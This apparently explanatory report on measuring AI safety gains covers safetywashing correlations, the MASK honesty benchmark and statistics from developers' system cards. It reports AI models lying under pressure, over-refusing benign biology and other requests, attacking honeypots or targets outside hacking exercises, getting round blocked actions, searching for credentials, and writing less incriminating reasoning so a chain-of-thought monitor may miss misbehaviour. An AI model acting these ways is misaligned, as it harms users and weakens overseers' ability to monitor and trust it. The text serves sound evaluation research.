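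A faulty test can hide a loss or exaggerate one. If a test marks every correct answer wrong on a tenth of its questions, it won't detect a true 10-point drop on questions of that kind, and the average score will understate the loss.

Xie and colleagues' results suggest an error in the opposite direction. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, random guessing scores roughly 10%. After safety training on the R1-ACT examples, s1.1-7B scored 4.3%. A model that had only lost knowledge should score higher by guessing. Many of its responses must have scored nothing for another reason, perhaps because it refused, reached the 5,000-token limit or gave its answer in a form that the grader didn't recognise. These are problems for users, but they are not a loss of knowledge, and some may be easy to fix.

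Even before safety training, s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on this test, half the score of an ordinary model of the same size, though it easily beat that model at mathematics. A tester who sees such a result should check the test before using it as a control. Reporting how many questions received a gradable answer would show how much of a drop in score comes from missing answers, just as the response rate does for safety scores.

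The best controls are tests on which the old model scores well above guessing and well below 100%, with enough questions for the chosen margin. Testers should also run these controls under the same conditions as the safety test. Lee and colleagues note that GPQA measures question answering, and that an agent's tool use and the practical value of its chemistry need separate tests.

### Losses inside an average

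OPSA raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning average by 2.5 points, but the whole increase came from two programming tests, including a jump from 82.9% to 93.3% on HumanEval. Scores fell slightly on all three mathematics and science tests. Fu and colleagues ran the programming tests with a setting that discourages repetition, because long reasoning can make a model repeat itself endlessly. Safety training is unlikely to teach programming, so it may have reduced the repetition instead. Qwen3-1.7B's average also rose slightly, while all three of its mathematics and science scores fell by 1.7 to 3.9 points.

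Losses can also fall on particular groups of users. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without safety training on harmless requests, one language at a time. A model may score low in a language because it was weak in that language even without safety training. Subtracting the score of the version without safety training isolates the loss that safety training caused in that language.

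People who work legitimately on dangerous subjects are also at risk. Suppose a general test has 5,000 questions, 100 of them on biology, and accuracy on those 100 falls from 70% to 40%. If nothing else changes, the overall score falls by only 0.6 points, so the model would easily pass with a 3-point margin.

A knowledge test may not detect the problem, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question about a toxin and still refuse to help a scientist design an antidote. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21 benign protein-design prompts that its predecessor had accepted, and a general science score might not have changed. A model that won't explain a security flaw to the engineer who has to fix it can also keep its full score on an ordinary programming test. Controls for these fields need realistic tasks from biologists and security engineers, with a separate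 result and margin for each field.

Setting a separate margin for each field makes the claim harder to establish. If the developer claims that ability held up in every field, the model must pass every test. This requires no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single failure defeats the claim. But if each of five independent tests has 80% power, a model that has lost no ability will pass all five only about a third of the time. Each field also needs enough questions of its own, about 310 for a margin of 5 points if the two versions' results differ on 10% of them.

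## Correlations between safety and capability across models

Customers who compare products from two developers have to adjust for capability statistically, because they can't run a before-and-after experiment, which needs two versions of one model. So do readers who compare this year's model with last year's, if the developer changed the size, the data and the training method all at once. The adjustment requires knowing how safety scores usually change with capability across many models.

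*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how scores on dozens of safety benchmarks correlate with capability across models, and several later studies build on its method or data.

### A capability score from twelve tests

Ren and colleagues gave 26 openly available chat models 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. They arranged the results in a table with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would dominate just because its scores were widely spread. They then looked for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component. If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled result of model $i$ on test $j$, and the squares of the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, then

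$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}.$$

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the 12 tests. It ranged from −7.56 for the smallest version of Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The values have meaning only relative to the other models in the set, and adding a model would change them all.

The second step compares two rankings of the same models, one by capability and one by safety. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

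$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Because it uses only ranks, it doesn't show how much safety scores change with a given rise in capability. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that tests for harmful and power-seeking choices, the correlation with capability was −0.50, even though the models' scores hardly differed.

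For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.815. The correlation between pairs of their own capability tests averaged 0.675, and they treat anything below 0.40 as low.

### What the signs mean

In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
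|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering correctly when the text settles the question | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Not falling back on stereotypes when the text leaves it open | −0.37 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.28, −0.31, −0.43 |
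| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

If a safety benchmark's scores have a strong positive correlation with capability, a developer can expect a better score just from training a more capable model. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions that invite a popular false answer, and a model does better on them if it knows the right answer. TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of 0.83 with training compute.

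A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score as less safe. The correlation is negative for WMDP because its questions cover hazardous subjects and each correct answer lowers the safety score, so a model that knows more biology does worse.

Ren and colleagues conclude that tests like WMDP are not prone to safetywashing, because raising capability lowers the score. But a developer could lower a model's capability and present the result as a safer model. A strong correlation, whether positive or negative, is therefore a reason to control for capability.

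About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability, and it was hard to guess which ones. AdvGLUE, for example, measures robustness by adding typos and misleading sentences to an ordinary language test. Its correlation with capability was 0.66, about the same as the ordinary test's (0.62).

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that new benchmarks be designed to keep this correlation low. They also say that developers should not claim a safety improvement unless it is larger than the gain in capability would explain. They think warnings from a benchmark's creators are not enough. For example, BBQ's creators included the disambiguated questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the disambiguated questions as a measure of safety.

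### Few models and related models

With 26 independent models, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.91, so the link between TruthfulQA and capability is secure for models of this kind. The jailbreak results are much less certain. The interval for the test with a correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.63 to 0.08. A study of 26 models has 80% power only for correlations of about 0.53 or stronger, positive or negative, so it can't reliably distinguish a "low" correlation from none.

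The 26 models aren't independent either. They come from eight developers, and eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5. Eight sizes of one model provide less information than eight unrelated models, just as ten wordings of one request provide less than ten different requests.

The correlations also depend on how the models were trained. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots. The jailbreak correlations were −0.62, −0.79 and −0.79, compared with −0.28, −0.31 and −0.43 for the chat models. This is probably because base models have had little training in refusing, so whether they can produce a harmful answer depends largely on their ability. Developers then add safety training of varying strength, which probably weakens the correlation. Ren and colleagues therefore advise measuring the correlations again as training methods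 change.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that correlations across a small set of models can be misleading. They ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can judge if records of an agent's actions are safe, and another, AgentHarm, tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

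When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Even with the full set, removing one developer's models shifted the correlation to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer.

Their results for capability were similarly unstable. They combined MMLU and GPQA into one score and compared it with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, but 0.07 across 19 models they added later. The two sets are too small to establish whether the relationship had changed.

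AgentHarm also gives a safe score to a model that attempts a harmful task and fails. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, 0.89, and the second-lowest score on GPQA. Another benchmark tests whether agents obey instructions planted in their data. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid response to only 116 of its 300 items. It resisted 12% of the attacks if invalid responses count as successful attacks, and 74% if they count as safe.

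*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models tend to take dangerous actions in fields such as cybersecurity. It reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and LMArena ratings, which are based on users' votes for the better of two answers. It concludes that capability and safety are largely separate. But the ratings are an imprecise measure of capability. In Ren and colleagues' data, an earlier version of the rating had a correlation of only 0.62 with the capability score, and such noise makes any relationship look weaker. Dividing 0.10 by 0.62 as a rough correction gives 0.16, which is still weak.

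### Adjusting a gain for capability

The slope $b$ of the line fitted through many models is the number of points of safety that usually go with a unit of capability. If $\Delta S$ is the difference in safety between two models and $\Delta C$ the difference in capability, then

$$\text{adjusted gain} = \Delta S - b\,\Delta C.$$

Suppose the slope is 2 points of safe rate per unit of capability, and a new model's safe rate is 2 points higher than its predecessor's while its capability is 0.8 units higher. The line predicts a rise of 1.6 points, which leaves an adjusted gain of 0.4 points.

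The same calculation can reveal progress that does not show in the raw scores. On sycophancy tests, for example, safety usually falls as capability rises. If the slope is −2, a model with 0.8 units more capability than its predecessor is predicted to score 1.6 points lower on safety. If its score is unchanged, it has gained 1.6 points relative to the trend.

The slope is itself an estimate, and its uncertainty belongs in the result. If the errors are independent,

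$$SE^2 = SE_{\Delta S}^2 + (\Delta C)^2\,SE_b^2 + b^2\,SE_{\Delta C}^2.$$

If the standard errors are 0.5 points for the difference in safety, 0.5 for the slope and 0.1 units for the difference in capability, the adjusted gain has a standard error of 0.67 points in both examples. In the first example, the 95% interval for the adjusted gain runs from −0.9 to 1.7 points, so the remaining 0.4 points could easily be zero. In the second, it runs from 0.3 to 2.9 points, so the model with the flat safety score has the stronger evidence of progress.

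Noise in the capability score makes the fitted line too flat. If a fifth of the score's variance is noise, a true slope of 2.5 will be estimated as 2. The true slope would predict the whole 2-point gain in the first example. A straight line also fits poorly near 100%, where no model has 2 points left to gain, so safety scores in that range need a statistical model based on odds.

Models also scatter around the line. If they typically lie 3 points above or below it, two unrelated models with the same capability will typically differ by about 4 points, for reasons that may have nothing to do with a new safety method. Successive models from one developer probably differ less, but an adjusted gain of 0.4 points would still be unremarkable. The two models may really differ by that much, but the difference alone would not show what caused it.

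### Newer capability scores

The 12 tests from 2024 are now too easy to separate the strongest models. GPT-4o already scored 100% on one and over 90% on three others that year. Adjusting for capability today requires a score that includes harder tests, but many models have never been evaluated on the same harder tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses both problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

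$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With $\alpha_b = 1$, one more unit of capability takes it from 50% to 73%. The step from three units above the difficulty to four takes it only from 95% to 98%. A small difference on an easy test can therefore reflect as much capability as a large difference on a harder one, which a weighted sum of test scores would miss.

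A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known results. Not every model needs a result on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the fit, so they set the scale by convention, giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses a different scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI. The choice of scale doesn't affect an adjusted gain, because the slope changes with the units.

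Reducing capability to one number is a bigger problem, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that includes images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. So two models with the same index can differ in the ability that matters for a safety test. The score that Wang and colleagues used has a similar gap, since MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and are weak measures of how well an agent uses tools. Repeating the adjustment with a second capability score is a sensible check. *Frontier Lag* did this, and two of its main results kept their direction.

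### What a correlation cannot settle

Developers with the money to train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. Suppose capability has no effect on safety, and the slope of 2 points per unit exists only because companies do more safety work on their larger models. In the first example above, safety work would then have produced the full 2-point gain, but the adjustment would attribute only 0.4 points to it. Conversely, if capability makes models easier to misuse and safety training offsets this, the correlation may be near zero even though both effects are strong. The difference between base and chat models on the jailbreak tests fits this pattern.

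Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these differences. Wang and colleagues did this for six developers with at least four models each. The correlation between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others. It averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaks, and 0.26 for jailbreaks. A correlation from four or five models is weak evidence by itself. The variation in safety at similar levels of capability is more informative. Among the more capable models, the share of decisions without blackmail or leaks ranged from 1% to 100%.

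Even when safety and capability scores are strongly correlated across models, a particular safety gain may not come from greater capability. TruthfulQA scores, for example, mostly follow capability, but a developer could find a method that raises them without changing the model's capability. A before-and-after experiment would detect that gain.

A more basic objection is that the source of a gain shouldn't matter. Someone who asks about a drug and gets a correct answer benefits equally whether the developer made the model more careful or more knowledgeable. Ren and colleagues reply that a problem that shrinks as models grow will probably shrink anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that persist or get worse. They add that the capability gains that reduce false answers also increase knowledge useful for weapons, so the overall risk may not fall.

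The first reply depends on today's correlations holding for future models, and the difference between base and chat models makes that doubtful. The second reply is stronger, but it concerns the total effect of a more capable model, not whether one of its risks has fallen. A hospital choosing a model to answer questions about drugs needs the unadjusted rate of false answers. The adjusted rate matters when a developer claims that a safety method produced the improvement, or when a funder is deciding which research to support.

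As Ren and colleagues say, a low correlation with capability does not prove that a safety test is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. One check is whether tests of the same property agree. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data for nine safety benchmarks that are hard to use for safetywashing. Many of them had very low correlations with each other, but the three jailbreak tests clearly agreed.

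*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) extended the comparison to 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to test the same capability ranked models in similar orders, but this was often not true of benchmarks meant to test the same safety property. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were frequently near or below zero. A word like "bias" may cover several distinct properties, so the study doesn't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Still, a gain on one test of refusal is weak evidence of a gain on another.

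Wang and colleagues found one clear case in which two safety tests agreed after they removed the influence of capability. They ranked the models on AgentHarm and on a separate jailbreak test, subtracted the part of each ranking that the capability ranking predicts, and correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled developers. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports a claim about compliance, not safety in general.

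### Metrics that leave accuracy out

Ren and colleagues prefer metrics that separate safety from capability by design, rather than relying on researchers to compare safety methods on the same model with existing benchmarks. They argue that such norms tend to weaken. For example, early research on recognising corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. They grant that the norm has held in some fields.

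The correlation between safety and capability can depend on the metric, as it does for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and the actual outcomes. RMS calibration error compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. Lower is better for both. Across chat models on MMLU, better Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while better RMS calibration errors had a correlation of only 0.201.

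The reason is visible when the Brier score is split in two. Let $c$ be the model's confidence in its chosen answer and $a(c)$ the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(a(c)-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

RMS calibration error is the square root of the first term. The second term shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, whether or not the model's confidence is appropriate. Three invented models, each with the same confidence in every answer, illustrate this.

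| Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first two models are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a much better (lower) Brier score because it is more accurate. The third is miscalibrated, but its Brier score is still less than half that of the first. Across models, the Brier score mostly measures accuracy, though it works well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays about the same.

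RMS calibration error doesn't completely remove the influence of accuracy. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation was 0.479, which is above Ren and colleagues' limit for a low correlation, although they say that their results barely changed with other data sets. With so few models, the difference between 0.201 and 0.479 could be due to chance.

R-Judge is another case where the correlation depends more on the metric than on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between MMLU scores and balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.16 with the share of safe records that the model recognised as safe. R-Judge's headline metric had the highest correlation, 0.76, but a program that labelled every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on that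 metric.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate honesty from knowledge in a similar way. TruthfulQA checks a model's answers against the facts, so a model can improve by learning more facts. MASK checks a model's answers against what the same model states when it has no incentive to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples has a prompt that pressures the model to make a false statement, and most also have neutral questions on the same point. If the model answers the neutral questions consistently, that answer counts as its belief. A statement under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automated pipeline agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time.

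Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (correlation 0.873), while honesty, measured as the share of examples without a lie, fell (correlation −0.599).

Small models' lack of knowledge explains part of that fall. A model can't contradict a belief it doesn't consistently hold, and MASK counts such cases as free of lies. Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, so Llama has the better honesty score. But Llama was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of examples, compared with 47.6% for Claude. In the other 73%, Llama was evasive or had no clear belief. Among the examples where each model was either explicitly honest or lied, Claude was honest 64% of the time and Llama 51%. A low response rate distorts an unsafe rate in the same way.

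When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues left out examples where the model had no belief, the correlation between honesty and compute stayed negative but became weaker. It disappeared under a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. There is therefore good evidence that larger models are not more honest, but weaker evidence that they are less honest.

MASK can still support a claim about a single pair of models, because it reports accuracy next to honesty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 80.1% accurate and lied in 33.4% of examples, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 82.2% accurate and lied in 26.6%. A difference of nearly 7 points on 1,500 examples is too large to be chance (z = 4.1 without pairing). The share of explicitly honest answers also rose from 27.7% to 47.6%, so the newer model did not simply evade more often. Knowledge of the facts in the test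 barely changed, so it can't explain much of the gain. Other abilities could have contributed, and so could a judge that treated the two models' styles differently.

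## Developers' safety reports and surveys of practice

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it announced that the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. This is a relative reduction given without a starting rate, so it could mean a fall from 50% to 9% or from 0.5% to 0.09%.

The number of prompts also affects how precisely a reduction can be measured. A fall from 11 responses to 2 is an 82% reduction, as is a fall from 1,100 to 200. If such responses were rare in the test, the 95% interval would be about 18% to 96% in the first case and 79% to 84% in the second.

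The 82% figure also measures how often the model responds, not how harmful its responses are. A model that refused 82% of all requests at random would get the same result, so a reader needs the over-refusal rates of both models. Because GPT-4 was much more capable than its predecessor, the figure also can't show how much of the improvement came from safety training.

### Two reports from September 2026

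Developers now publish far more safety results than a single percentage. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a short public summary and a system card, a long document on a model's abilities, risks and test results. The summary, *Safety overview* (2026), describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and "significantly" safer and more robust. It gives numbers for only one of these comparisons. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for severe misbehaviour as Sol. Most of the other figures are in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

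Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model scored better than any earlier model on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests models in thousands of simulated scenarios. But the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Claude Opus 5 to single harmful requests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

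The table compares the two reports on the information readers of the GPT-4 claim would have wanted. The capability figures for Astra come from OpenAI, as reported by The Next Web (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 against Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new rates | Severe flags: 0.135% → 0.063%; rates for many other tests | Harmless responses "slightly lower", no rate in the summary |
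| Number of prompts | 54,218 tasks for the flags; missing beside many other rates | None in the summary |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals for fixed jailbreak prompts | Election results "within the margin of error" |
| Over-refusal | Lower on OpenAI's own tests, higher on an outside biology test | "Rarely", no rate in the summary |
| Capability | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks): 37.3% → 57.9% | Gains in coding, mathematics and science |
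| Changes to the tests | New alignment tests, revised 19 days after release | Alignment tests extended to longer and impossible tasks |

Neither comparison holds capability fixed, so the table can't separate the effect of safety training from that of general progress. Both companies can still claim that a particular product behaves better than the last one.

Readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the Opus 5.5 comparisons in the summary. "Slightly lower" could mean a tenth of a point or two points. The election result might be within the margin of error because the models are alike, or because the test was too small to detect a difference.

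Repeated comparisons of this kind can also hide a gradual decline. Anthropic described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8, and then Opus 5.5 as broadly comparable to Opus 5. If each of four releases were half a point less safe than the one before, each might be described as "comparable" to its predecessor even though the total loss was two points. Also testing each new model against a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

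Opus 5.5 is another example of why a reader needs refusal rates for both malicious and benign requests. As an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. That could reflect a more permissive setting rather than better or worse judgement. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Without the rates, a reader can't tell whether either model is on a better trade-off curve than its predecessor.

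Outside testing does not fill this gap. Anthropic's announcement names METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, among Opus 5.5's external testers. But METR (2026) studied whether the model would speed up AI research, and states that its summary does not assess the model's alignment. Knowing that a model was externally tested is therefore of little use without knowing what the testers measured.

### What the Astra counts support

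The simulation is the easiest result in the Astra report to check because OpenAI gives the counts. The company took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn. An automated monitor then graded the result for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 and Astra received 34. There were no flags at severity 4.

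The rate fell by 0.072 percentage points (unpaired 95% interval 0.035 to 0.109). This is a relative reduction of 53% (interval about 30% to 69%), so "roughly half" is a fair description. Both models worked on the same tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks produced a flag for both. If none did, McNemar's test gives a z of about 3.8, and any overlap would make z larger.

This result could be weaker than it appears, since one engineer may have submitted many similar requests from the same project. Such clustering would have to multiply the variance by about 3.7 before the difference stopped being significant at the 5% level. That seems unlikely for events this rare, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a confidence interval that accounts for clustering by user or project.

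Mistakes by the monitor are harder to rule out. The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought. OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there, so the monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. If it caught 90% of severe cases from Sol but only 70% from Astra, the true numbers would be about 81 for Sol and 49 for Astra, and the reduction would be 40% instead of 53%.

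The whole difference would disappear only if the monitor were less than half as sensitive to Astra's misbehaviour as to Sol's. OpenAI says many highly destructive actions are recognisable without the chain of thought, which makes so large a gap in sensitivity less plausible. A sample of tasks labelled by people who don't know which model performed them would be better evidence.

Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell overall from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent. A company that gives the agent access to sensitive accounts may care more about that category than about the overall rate.

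The next table gives other comparisons from the system card, all stated as failure rates. I­ntervals are unpaired and use the normal approximation.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks that succeeded | 41.0% | 8.5% | 27 to 38 points |
| Runs with falsified data labels | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 | 26 to 45 points |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% | No counts given |
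| Same, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% | No counts given |
| Harmful biology requests not refused | 33.8% | 17.1% | No counts given |
| Benign biology requests refused | 1.0% | 4.7% | No counts given |

The two biology rows come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the models together with their safeguards. OpenAI describes Astra as better at both handling harmful requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals, but it bases that claim on its own tests of the model without outside safeguards. In SecureBio's test, the version with safeguards refused nearly five times as many benign requests as before.

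The extra refusals are still much better targeted than random ones. Refusing extra requests at random until over-refusal rose from 1.0% to 4.7% would have raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 66.2% to only about 67.5%. It actually rose to 82.9%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful and the test rates carried over, the new version would refuse about 220 more benign requests for each additional harmful one.

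A statistically clear safety gain can also come from a model refusing more requests in general. On the cyber jailbreaks, the small model GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of requests and the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### Tests built from an old model's failures

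The largest gains in the Astra report are on fixed jailbreak prompts. On one set of high-risk biology prompts, the refusal rate rose from 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% for Astra. OpenAI explains that attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were expected. OpenAI also built its main safety benchmarks around cases its existing models did not yet handle well.

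Selecting prompts this way exaggerates progress. In the invented case, suppose the new model fixes 25 of the old model's 40 failures, repeats the other 15, and adds 15 new ones. On all 1,000 prompts, the unsafe rate falls from 4% to 3%. If the developer keeps only the 40 prompts on which the old model failed, the rate falls from 100% to 37.5%. If the developer instead keeps the 30 prompts on which the new model failed, the old model looks twice as safe, with 15 failures to the new model's 30.

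Such prompts are still useful for checking that known weaknesses are gone, but they don't measure how much safer a model is in general. To measure that, the developer needs prompts chosen without regard to how either model answers them.

As a partial precaution, OpenAI took half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, so success on those prompts can't come from training on that attacker's output. The system card reports a single rate for both halves combined. Even if all of Astra's failures on the cyber prompts were in the held-out half, it would have refused 83% of that half. Calculating the gain would require a separate rate for Sol.

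The choice of scenario can matter as much as the choice of model. In one of OpenAI's tests, agents worked on very difficult hacking exercises in which they could also attack a forbidden shortcut, called a honeypot. Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. Astra solved only 1.3% of the problems, so success at the assigned task doesn't explain why it didn't attack the honeypot.

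But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a different result when it put Astra in other simulated hacking exercises. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%, with an interval from about 9% to 15%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Changing the instructions therefore cut the rate by more than 11 points with the same model. A developer who tested an old model under the first instructions and a new one under the second could report a large safety gain that came entirely from the instructions.

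Changes to the test have a similar effect. On 22 September, OpenAI published results from slightly updated versions of several alignment tests. Sol's rate of trying to get round a blocked action rose from 5% to 7.3%, and its rate of attacking the honeypot rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. Astra's rate was zero both times, so its advantage on the first test grew by 2.3 percentage points. Random variation may explain part of these changes.

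OpenAI handled the change properly by running both the old and new models on the updated tests. Comparing Astra's new result with Sol's published one would have mixed a change of model with a change of test. OpenAI warns readers against such comparisons between system cards because its policies, graders and data sets change over time. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on an earlier card, the blogger thezvi complains that these changes make many of that card's measurements incompatible with those in past cards.

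Changes in grading can produce very large differences. *Section 8*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a 94% rate of appropriate responses for that model in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. It attributes the improvement to updated graders. If different graders scored the two models, the 30-point difference can't be read as a change in behaviour.

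Developers have good reasons to replace tests. OpenAI, for example, retired two older tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. If developers ran the old test alongside the new one for one more release, readers could connect the old results with the new ones.

### Public and internal test sets

Larger test sets can make a result statistically secure but harder for outsiders to check. One example is deliberative alignment, a method Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024 that teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. Beyer and colleagues re-examined the results and found that key ones would be inconclusive at the 5% level if based only on public data sets.

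The method may still have worked, since the public sets are small. Suppose a new method lowers over-refusal from 10% to 6%. With 250 harmless prompts, the size of XSTest, the unpaired z is about 1.7, just short of significance. With 10,000 prompts, z would be more than 10.

Guan and colleagues also had internal data, and Beyer and colleagues note that several companies have collected over-refusal sets much larger and more varied than the public ones. Their size reduces chance error, and they can include longer conversations and subjects that public tests barely cover. Unpublished prompts are also less likely to end up in another company's training data.

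Outsiders, however, can't read the prompts, so they can't check whether the "harmful" ones are harmful, how many are near copies of one another, or whether the model was trained on similar ones. They also can't check whether the developer tried several test sets and reported the best result. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out any of these problems.

Errors in running a test are also hard for outsiders to find. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. Another team could have repeated that test and noticed a discrepancy because HealthBench is public, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat tests that use conversations drawn from ChatGPT.

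Developers could release a random sample of the internal prompts, let an independent group run the full set, or publish the results for each prompt without the text. The last option would reveal nothing dangerous or private, and it would let readers run a paired test and correct for clusters.

Academic papers have the opposite problem. They use public prompts more often but rarely report how uncertain their results are, as the review by Machado and colleagues suggested. Beyer and colleagues find the same in papers on attacks and defences, and name the paper by Guan and colleagues as one of the few exceptions.

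Developers who report whether a loss is statistically significant should do the same for a small gain on the same test. In the Astra report, OpenAI describes Astra's worse result on hateful images as not statistically significant, and says the same of declines for GPT-6 Sol on extremism and for GPT-6 Luna on sexual content involving minors. These statements, like those about losses of ability, are useful only with an interval.

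### Models that recognise a test

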